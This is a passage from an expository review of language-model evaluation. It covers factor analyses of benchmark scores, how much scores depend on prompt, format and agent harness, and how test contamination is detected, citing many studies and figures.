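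Larger models scored higher on all three abilities. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, and zero was within the margin of error. This weak correlation fits Kaplan's objection that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.

But 29 language models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted badly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, found almost the same three factors in the same language models. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Two outliers like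 these can create a high correlation between any tests on which they both excel. That may be why GSM8K correlated at 0.92 with TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-copies. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialist knowledge. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73.

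The four-ability model failed because its best solution included negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model did not fit well enough either. The model that did fit had a general factor affecting all 12 tests, a weaker factor for the reading and knowledge tests, and separate allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

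In studies of people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac thought it might be stronger in models partly because benchmarks have many questions and models do not get tired, so the scores contain less random error. They also thought their tests were more alike than a full set of human intelligence tests, which would include spatial puzzles, so they called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. They left open whether it reflects an ability to solve new problems or only acquired expertise.

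Even a factor this strong leaves 34.4% of the variance in scores unexplained. Scores on a typical test in the study had a standard deviation of 20 points. If someone knew a model's general ability exactly and used it to predict the model's score, the standard deviation around the predicted score would still be about 12 points. A small lead on an index is therefore weak evidence about which of two models will do better on any particular test.

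More recent samples give similar figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. In the data behind *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but a comparison with random data supported keeping up to three factors.

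The studies that found one factor and those that found three disagree less than it seems, because the number of factors a study reports depends partly on which layer of ability it describes. Research on human intelligence often arranges abilities in layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51, so a general factor could sit above their factors in the same way.

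### Predicting new tasks from a few components

If a few hidden quantities underlie many scores, they should help predict scores on other tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried this with 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component of the models' benchmark scores captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Another gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and a third gave weight mainly to programming.

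Within a family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues wrote this as

*S* = θ log *C* + ν,

where *S* is a model's list of component values, *C* is its training computation, and θ and ν are the same for every model in a family. To predict a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve from *S* to the task score.

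The researchers fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The test tasks included multiplication and unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought ability appeared suddenly at a certain size. Predictions from the components were accurate, and much better than those from computation alone. The researchers also published their formulas before newer models came out, and the forecasts held up on those models, including one with 405 billion weights. In another experiment, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of much weaker models.

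This is better evidence for shared structure than a high percentage of explained variance, because the predictions could have failed. But Ruan and colleagues used three components to make them, and three worked best in most of their experiments. The programming test had a large weight in predicting agent scores. The success of the predictions therefore supports a few abilities more than a single one.

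### What could produce a general factor

Krakauer separates two claims that people often conflate: that test scores are correlated in a way that lets a single factor summarise them well, and that a single capacity causes the correlations. The evidence for the statistical claim is strong in both people and models, but it does not establish the causal one.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor can arise without a general ability. If there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random 60 of them, any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. One factor will then account for about 60% of the variance across the tests. According to another theory, mutualism, separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others to develop.

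Thomson's account suits language models well, since pretraining could supply a very large number of small skills. For most benchmarks, it predicts the same results as the theory of one general ability, and researchers rarely know enough about the training data to build a test that would distinguish the two.

Differences in model size may also explain differences in general ability. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, general ability correlated with the number of weights at 0.54, so a linear relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variance. But the number of weights is a rough measure of scale, because developers can also train a small model on more text. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that within one family, the first component closely tracks training computation. Across families, it also reflects how well the developer used that computation.

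Developers' training practices could also make scores correlate. Models learn from overlapping web text, and a developer usually tries to improve mathematics, coding and factual knowledge in the same release, so scores would rise together across releases even if these abilities were unconnected inside a model. But extra training for particular tests probably does not explain the general factor. After Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, the scores came close to what a single factor would produce, so unequal preparation seems to hide the general factor more than it creates it.

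Finally, benchmark scores may correlate simply because the tests resemble one another. Haznitrama and colleagues built three tests from the tools that psychologists use to examine patients and tried them on ten models. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, which the researchers took partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But one part, in which a model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

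If the general factor covered everything models do, the correlation should have been much higher than 0.09. But the comparison included at most ten models, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Several models also did much better when the same kind of task was presented as text, so the image version may have tested mainly how well they could recognize the shapes.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creativity, and a single creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that a measure of reasoning could predict, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance. Creativity scores therefore share something that this measure of reasoning does not capture, which could be model size or another common cause.

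### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to take size out of the picture. The thesis argues that earlier studies had mistaken the scale of a model for one of its abilities, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that gives scale its own place in the equations:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*, and *x* = *Lf* + *e*.

The number of weights *n* affects the abilities *f*, which in turn affect the scores. The term *u* accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size, and *e* again covers what is specific to each test.

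Kearns also changed the scores before the analysis. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, as in item response models, while ordinary factor analysis assumes straight lines. The transformation is

*x* = log((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share expected from guessing. On a task with two options, a score of 75% becomes 0 and a score of 95% becomes 2.2. (The full formula also shifts and rescales the result for each task.)

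The data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Kearns fitted five factors in four ways, with and without size and with and without the transformation. Lower values of the error measure in the table are better, and values up to 0.10 are usually acceptable.

| Size in the model | Scores transformed | Error of fit | Largest factor's share of explained variance |
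|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.088 | 72% |
| Yes | No | 0.089 | – |
| No | Yes | 0.062 | 41% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.068 | 41% |

In the ordinary analysis, one factor dominated. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion caused by the language models' size. The table does not support this, because the dominant factor disappears once the scores are transformed, whether or not the analysis includes size. Adding size slightly worsened the fit. It improved two other measures, which weigh how probable a model makes the data against its complexity, but that mainly shows that size helps predict scores.

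A simpler check in the thesis supports the same conclusion. The average correlation between scores on the 19 tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of weights could predict, the average was still 0.48, which is about the usual correlation between mental tests in people. Some of the remaining correlation could come from differences in training data or computation, which the number of weights does not measure.

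The three large factors may partly reflect task difficulty. One is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, and it rises early as models grow. Another appears later and affects tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and affects tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns interprets the factors as different capabilities, but the same order could appear if the tasks differed mainly in difficulty.

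Kearns then tested prediction on each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimating language models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the link between these abilities and the held-out task using the 80% of language models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' principal-component method. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the total gap came from a single task about sequences of events.

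Predicting from size alone did far worse than either, with an error of 3.56. If the common part of the scores only reflected the number of weights, adding a model's results on other tasks would not have improved predictions based on its size. It improved them a great deal, so size does not fully explain the differences in ability that models show across tasks. Kearns's results are stronger evidence for this than for the claim that the new method is better.

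### Why models are not like a sample of people

Psychologists who test a few thousand people usually want to generalise to a population that exists independently of the test. It is much less clear what population a set of language models represents. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly as developers compete. Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and optimise it for benchmarks they already know.

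Release dates alone can create a general factor. Early models are bad at almost everything and late models are good at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between any two tests. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models on five benchmarks. The analysis then split the models by period, using four benchmarks on general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

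| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised once developers began training them for reasoning, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. With four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Saturation could also lower the correlations, because small accidental differences then determine how the models rank on a test.

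Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are also closely related, so 4,395 of them provide less independent evidence than 4,395 people would. Ilić and Gignac therefore cut their sample to 591 models. They got very similar results with 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the general factor does not seem to depend on including near-copies.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence of how abilities are related within a single model. Even if models with better mathematics scores usually write better code, a month of extra mathematics training may not improve an existing model's code, because the higher-scoring models had more training of every kind, not only in mathematics. Similarly, a low general score gives regulators some reassurance about a model that its developer trained broadly, but much less about one trained for a single dangerous skill.

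### Generality without a theory of intelligence

A general factor describes how models differ and does not measure how much they can do. Ilić and Gignac's factor covers weak models as well as strong ones. A group of models could all fail at most tasks and still show a strong general factor if the slightly better models were better at every task. Someone who asks whether a model is general usually wants to know how many different kinds of task it can do.

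Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure this directly and stop asking about intelligence. They define generality as expected performance over a distribution *Q* of tasks:

*G*(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*, *t*)], with task *t* drawn from *Q*,

where *f*(*M*, *t*) is model *M*'s score on task *t*. They contrast this with two further assumptions. "Stability" holds that a fixed set of tasks can represent a model's ability, and "realism" holds that a hidden property, intelligence, produces the scores.

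Dhar and colleagues describe three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot to do well on average across all three sports. The second decides that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that a single athletic ability underlies all three sports and tries to build it, but the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that someone can aim for broad performance without believing in a general ability. It does not show that no such ability exists, because Dhar and colleagues made the incompatible demands part of the story.

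They also point out that an average hides where a model fails. Take two models that each solve half of a set of tasks. One solves all of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. A user can rely on the former for easy work but cannot rely on the latter for anything. Dhar and colleagues therefore propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely success is spread:

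Γ = 1 / *S*,

where *S* is the spread. The model that solves only the easy tasks has a smaller spread and so a higher Γ. But a model that could solve nothing except the very easiest tasks would have a higher value still. Γ measures how predictable a model's successes are, and it needs the average beside it to say how much the model can do.

Dropping intelligence from the definition removes one dispute, but researchers must still choose *Q*, and the BenchHub results showed that this choice can change how models rank. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but nobody has a list of everything people will ask a model to do.

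An average over *Q* also gives no basis for predicting performance on a task outside *Q*. To make that prediction, an evaluator needs scores to be connected in some regular way, as they were when Ruan and colleagues predicted the results of stronger models. The connection could come from one ability, three, or a thousand overlapping skills. Forecasting depends less on which of these is true than on whether the pattern will hold for the next generation of models.

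## How much a score depends on the prompt and the answer format

Indices and factor analyses use scores obtained with a particular prompt, answer format and scoring program. If any of these changes, the same model can get a different score on the same questions. A prompted score therefore reflects both the model and the procedure, and two scores are comparable only if the procedures match.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

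In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face reran the test with three programs: the code from MMLU's creators, HELM's code, and the version of EleutherAI's harness that the leaderboard used.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
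| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

On MMLU, LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 8 points with the benchmark's original code but lost to it by 4 with the harness. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance cannot explain differences this large.

All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, and the wording of the prompts differed only slightly. The harness left out the line naming the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the model's most probable next token, so a model got no point if some other token was more probable than all four letters. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each with its letter and the text after it.

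The first two programs gave nearly the same scores, so the harness's scoring of whole answers probably caused most of the discrepancy. But Hugging Face did not test scoring and wording separately. Volunteers soon rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original.

### Order, spacing and wording

Even with the same program, the order of the examples can decide whether a model seems able to do a task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews and had it classify others. They tried ten sets of four reviews, each in every possible order. Reordering a set could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

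The model tended to repeat labels that were common in the prompt or came near its end. When the prompt gave three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. It also favoured answers that were common in its pretraining text.

Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the review with "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input, where an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for an uninformative input, like the ratio that Brown and colleagues used on some tests. If a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the corrected values are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. In those cases the model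 could already distinguish positive from negative reviews, and its low score came mostly from a misplaced cut-off between the two labels.

Prompt formatting also affects scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only features such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a word like "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and kept the examples fixed. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. In a larger search with GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity to formatting.

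These gaps are between extremes, so two formats picked at random usually differ by less. The format can also change which model wins, which matters more to someone reading a leaderboard. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model does not affect them all equally.

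In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects the ranking of models. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. They then ranked up to 16 models with each paraphrase and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On one task, the larger version of T0 came first with one wording and ninth with another.

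Each paraphrase had only 100 test items, so chance produced some of this reshuffling. But the differences between wordings were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks, and some were large. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% on a question of the form "Which word is a rhyme for X, Y or Z?" and 85% when a colon replaced the comma. Perhaps the comma made X, Y and Z look like a single list.

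Scores on multiple-choice tests can also change with the order of the options, even though the model only has to pick one. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after editing questions with options like "all of the above". Among 11 models, Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, while a chat version of LLaMA-2 rose from ninth to fifth. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

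Alzahrani and colleagues also changed the full test, for example by replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols or by scoring each option without showing the others. Some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking, while Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never moved by more than two, so models differ in how much they depend on the usual layout.

### How much models of 2026 still vary

All of those experiments used models that are now obsolete, but *Brittlebench* (2026) found that leading models still had the same kind of sensitivity as small open ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost about 2% on MMLU when the questions contained typing errors. That drop is much smaller than the swings Zhao and colleagues saw, but leading models often score within 2 or 3 points of each other on such tests, and the variation was enough to reorder rankings.

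Paraphrasing questions can also change a model's individual answers without changing its overall accuracy. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened and the rough ranking of models stayed the same. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but a user who asks a question only once could get a different answer by wording it differently.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for variation. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent a creature from another planet and other models judge how unusual it is. *AlienBench* tested six wordings of the request. The median correlation between the model rankings from two wordings was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.58. Mistral Large 4's score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. Each model wrote only ten responses per wording in this check, so some of the disagreement is noise.

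*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger span, averaging 74.7 points of accuracy between different valid phrasings across eight models and three benchmarks. The size of this span depends heavily on how researchers choose the phrasings. Suppose each question has ten phrasings, and a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each one correctly. Choosing one phrasing per question at random gives a score of about 80%. Choosing the worst phrasing separately for every question gives 11%, and choosing the best gives almost 100%. The span can therefore be large even when any two ordinary prompts would give very similar scores.

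### When few-shot evaluation uses many examples

Because scores depend so much on the prompt, testers often try several and keep the one that works best on labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that such an evaluation is not truly few-shot. If a prompt contains five examples but the tester chose it by checking its accuracy on 500 others, the result depends on 505 labels. They called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that the fair comparison is with a system trained on all 505.

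In true few-shot learning, the tester has to choose the prompt using only the few examples available. With five examples, the tester can leave out each one in turn, put the other four in the prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for the one left out. The tester then picks the prompt with the best overall result.

Perez and colleagues tested this way of choosing a prompt, using only five examples, on nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The test covered 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. A second method that used the same five examples did about as badly.

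So a published few-shot score may be well above what a user with only a few labelled examples would get. It is still a fair measure of how well the model can do with a carefully chosen prompt.

Zero-shot scores can have the same problem, as when Wei and colleagues chose FLAN's best template on labelled data.

### Formats that hide a small model's ability

A test may also demand skills unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. In psychology studies, for example, young children sometimes fail a task because they do not understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They compared a simple format with a more demanding one for each ability, using 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, none of them instruction-tuned.

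In the simple format of a grammar test, the tester compares the probabilities that a model gives to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding format, the tester shows the model both sentences and asks which is more correct. In a test of number patterns, the tester either compares the probabilities of listed answers or has the model write the missing digits.

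Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds:

gap = log(*p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₛ)) − log(*p*ₔ / (1 − *p*ₔ)),

where *p*ₛ is accuracy in the simple format and *p*ₔ accuracy in the demanding one. In an invented example, a small model scores 60% and 20%, and a large one scores 90% and 80%. Their gaps are 1.8 and 0.8. The large model leads by 30 points in the simple format and by 60 in the demanding one, so the choice of format doubles its apparent advantage.

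The real models mostly followed this pattern. The gap shrank significantly as models got larger for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. It did not shrink significantly for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia family was an exception on several tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the simple format revealed its abilities earlier. When researchers claim that an ability appears only above a certain size, the way they tested for it may therefore be part of the reason.

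The simple format is better for finding out what a small model has learned, but a company that needs the model to write answers should test it on written answers. A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than a few listed alternatives and still never write it.

### Tools, time limits and agent software

With agents, the procedure includes the program that connects the model to its tools, called a harness or scaffold, and the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores with the most and least generous computing resources. The makers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with plenty of time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

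The choice of harness can matter much more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from a short version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses, even though each model scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose one.

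However, harnesses do not always preserve the order. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two others with Qwen3.8-27B. Many of the model's responses hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a different set of tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference that mostly reflects whether someone set up the software properly.

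When researchers set up everything carefully, the choice of harness can have little effect on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. These percentages understate the effects. If about half of the runs succeed, they correspond to success rates that typically differ from the average by about 3 points for harnesses and 8 points for models. The harness also affected token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

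Some reported harness effects may be just noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores from single runs of the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Noise is larger on small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by up to 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and noise alone could account for about two of them.

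Faulty tasks can also lower scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.96). Such defects therefore matter more for measuring how much of the work an agent can do than for finding out which agent is best.

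### A fixed prompt, an average or the best result

The easiest remedy is to give every model the same published prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this after developers, including Google with Gemini Ultra, had reported MMLU scores using non-standard prompting. CRFM used simple standard prompts and published every prompt and answer. This approach compares models under the same known conditions and stops developers from gaining an advantage by choosing their own prompts. But the result may depend on which models suit the shared prompt.

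Averaging over many prompts shows how well a model does when nobody has tuned the wording for it. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average to developers who are presenting a new model, and the best result to someone building one application with a fixed template. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B both scored 74% with their best prompts, the highest of all the models, but their averages were 17% and 15%. The averages are more relevant to a company whose customers will type their own requests.

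Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products that handle many tasks:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average)).

Falcon's score would be 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%. This measure penalises models that work well only with a few prompts, but it is harder to interpret, because 32% is neither a typical result nor one that a careful developer would get.

A model's average score across paraphrases of a prompt can be estimated without running every paraphrase on every test item. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item a randomly chosen paraphrase and repeated this 20 times. Even one pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average and takes no more model calls than an ordinary test. Model-written paraphrases are also usually safe to use, since removing the faulty ones by hand barely changed the rankings.

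The third remedy is to try several procedures and report the best result. *No Second Run* (2026), a November paper from SII and Xinxu AI, did this for a model with 30 billion weights during pretraining. It scored the same saved versions of the model by comparing likelihoods, by providing solved examples, and by giving zero-shot instructions that asked for different answer formats. On HumanEval, a programming test, the highest-scoring procedure changed during training. With a single procedure, the model could therefore have appeared to stall when it had only become better suited to another format. The paper used the highest score on each benchmark as an estimate of what the model could do.

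They mostly used one default procedure per benchmark to compare their model with others. Gemma 4 followed instructions poorly, so they tried several procedures for it and used the best one. It still came last of seven models, averaging 55.7 against 73.1 for their own, so its rank is unlikely to be due to too few attempts. The order of the other models is less certain because they might also have scored higher with different procedures.

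Taking the best result also tends to overstate a score, for the same reason that choosing the best of many versions raises an Arena rating. A tester can avoid this by choosing the procedure on one set of items and reporting the score on another. The bias matters less when a tester is tracking one model during training, since it is probably similar each time.

The search also has to treat right and wrong answers alike. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each multiple-choice option by its most probable paraphrase. When the researchers paraphrased only the correct option, scores rose by 5 to 9 points, because only that option could benefit from a more probable wording.

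The best score across procedures is the most useful one for assessing whether a model could do something dangerous, because someone misusing the model needs only one procedure that works. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a model that has it can still score low if the testers didn't try a procedure that brings it out. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that the ability is missing when the testers have tried a wide range of procedures.

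Agent tests involve the same choice. Running every model in the same agent program is like using a fixed prompt, while letting each developer use its own program is closer to reporting the best result. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent program, so buyers can look up the one they plan to use.

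## How exposure to test items and test tasks changes scores

Even when every tester uses the same prompt and program, a score depends on what the model was trained on. Contamination means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. Training on the test task means that developers use their knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark, for instance by training the model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, without using the benchmark's own items.

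Exposure to test items (contamination) and exposure to test tasks both undermine the claim that a model is new to a task, and so make its success without training weaker evidence of general ability. They need different remedies. An evaluator can avoid contamination by writing new questions, but a model that has practised the task will still have an advantage on new questions of the same kind.

### How GPT-3's developers searched for leaked items

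Most of GPT-3's training text came from the web, which also contains many test sets and the pages that test writers copied from. Before training, its developers searched for any run of 13 words that occurred in both a benchmark and the training text. They removed each match with a 200-character window around it, and dropped any document that this split into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents, because most were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

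A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so the developers measured how much the remaining overlap mattered. They called a test item "dirty" if it shared a run of words (usually 8 to 13 of them) with any training document, and "clean" if it did not. Then they compared GPT-3's few-shot scores on the two groups. These are some of the results:

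| Benchmark | Share of clean items | All items | Dirty items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (F1) | 1% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| DROP (F1) | 7% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Winograd | 40% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | 57% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA | 71% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 83% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 98% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |

On a quarter of the benchmarks, the program flagged more than half of the items. Yet most scores barely changed without the flagged items, and benchmarks with a larger share of flagged items did not show larger drops.

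Much of the overlap was harmless. For the reading tests QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2.0, the developers inspected matches by hand and found the passages in the training text but never the questions and answers, so the model still had to work out the answers. The 7-point drop on DROP probably occurred because the few clean items were of a different kind, and QuAC had only 38 clean items, too few to support a conclusion.

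The PIQA result is harder to dismiss, because GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the dirty items than on the clean ones, and with 1,838 items in total that gap is far too large to be chance. Memorisation would explain it, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, also did worse on the clean items. The developers suspected that the items crowdworkers had copied from web pages were easier. They could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA score with an asterisk. They did the same for Winograd after finding 132 of its 273 problems in the training text, although a 4-point difference on so few problems could easily be chance.

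The PIQA case shows the method's main weakness, which is that clean and dirty items may differ in difficulty as well as in exposure. The search also misses reworded or translated test items. Easier clean items could have hidden higher scores from memorisation on many benchmarks, but only if the same coincidence occurred on each one. The analysis is good evidence that leaked answers did not produce most of GPT-3's scores. The developers withheld their results on five language modelling tests because the training data contained almost all of the test text.

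"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a simpler check for arithmetic. Only 17 of 2,000 program-generated three-digit additions appeared in the training text. GPT-3 got 80.2% of such additions right with examples in its prompt, so it cannot have been reciting most of the answers.

### New questions, old questions

Writing new questions is a more direct test for contamination than sorting old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI built GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people could solve the problems. No existing model could have trained on GSM1k, so a model that did much worse on it than on GSM8K had probably learned something specific to GSM8K.

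Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families scored lower at almost every size. Models that gave a high probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two models on GSM8K, but not the rise in the best scores from 74% to 95%.

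Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k cannot reveal whether a model has trained on similar problems, because both sets contain the same kind of problem. A model that had trained on hundreds of thousands of such problems would do equally well on both.

Checking whether a model has already seen test items is easier when the items are dated. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, recall that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the more recent problems it was given. Unless the newer problems were much harder, GPT-4 must have been relying on memorized solutions. OpenAI had reported a strong Codeforces result and said that there was no contamination.

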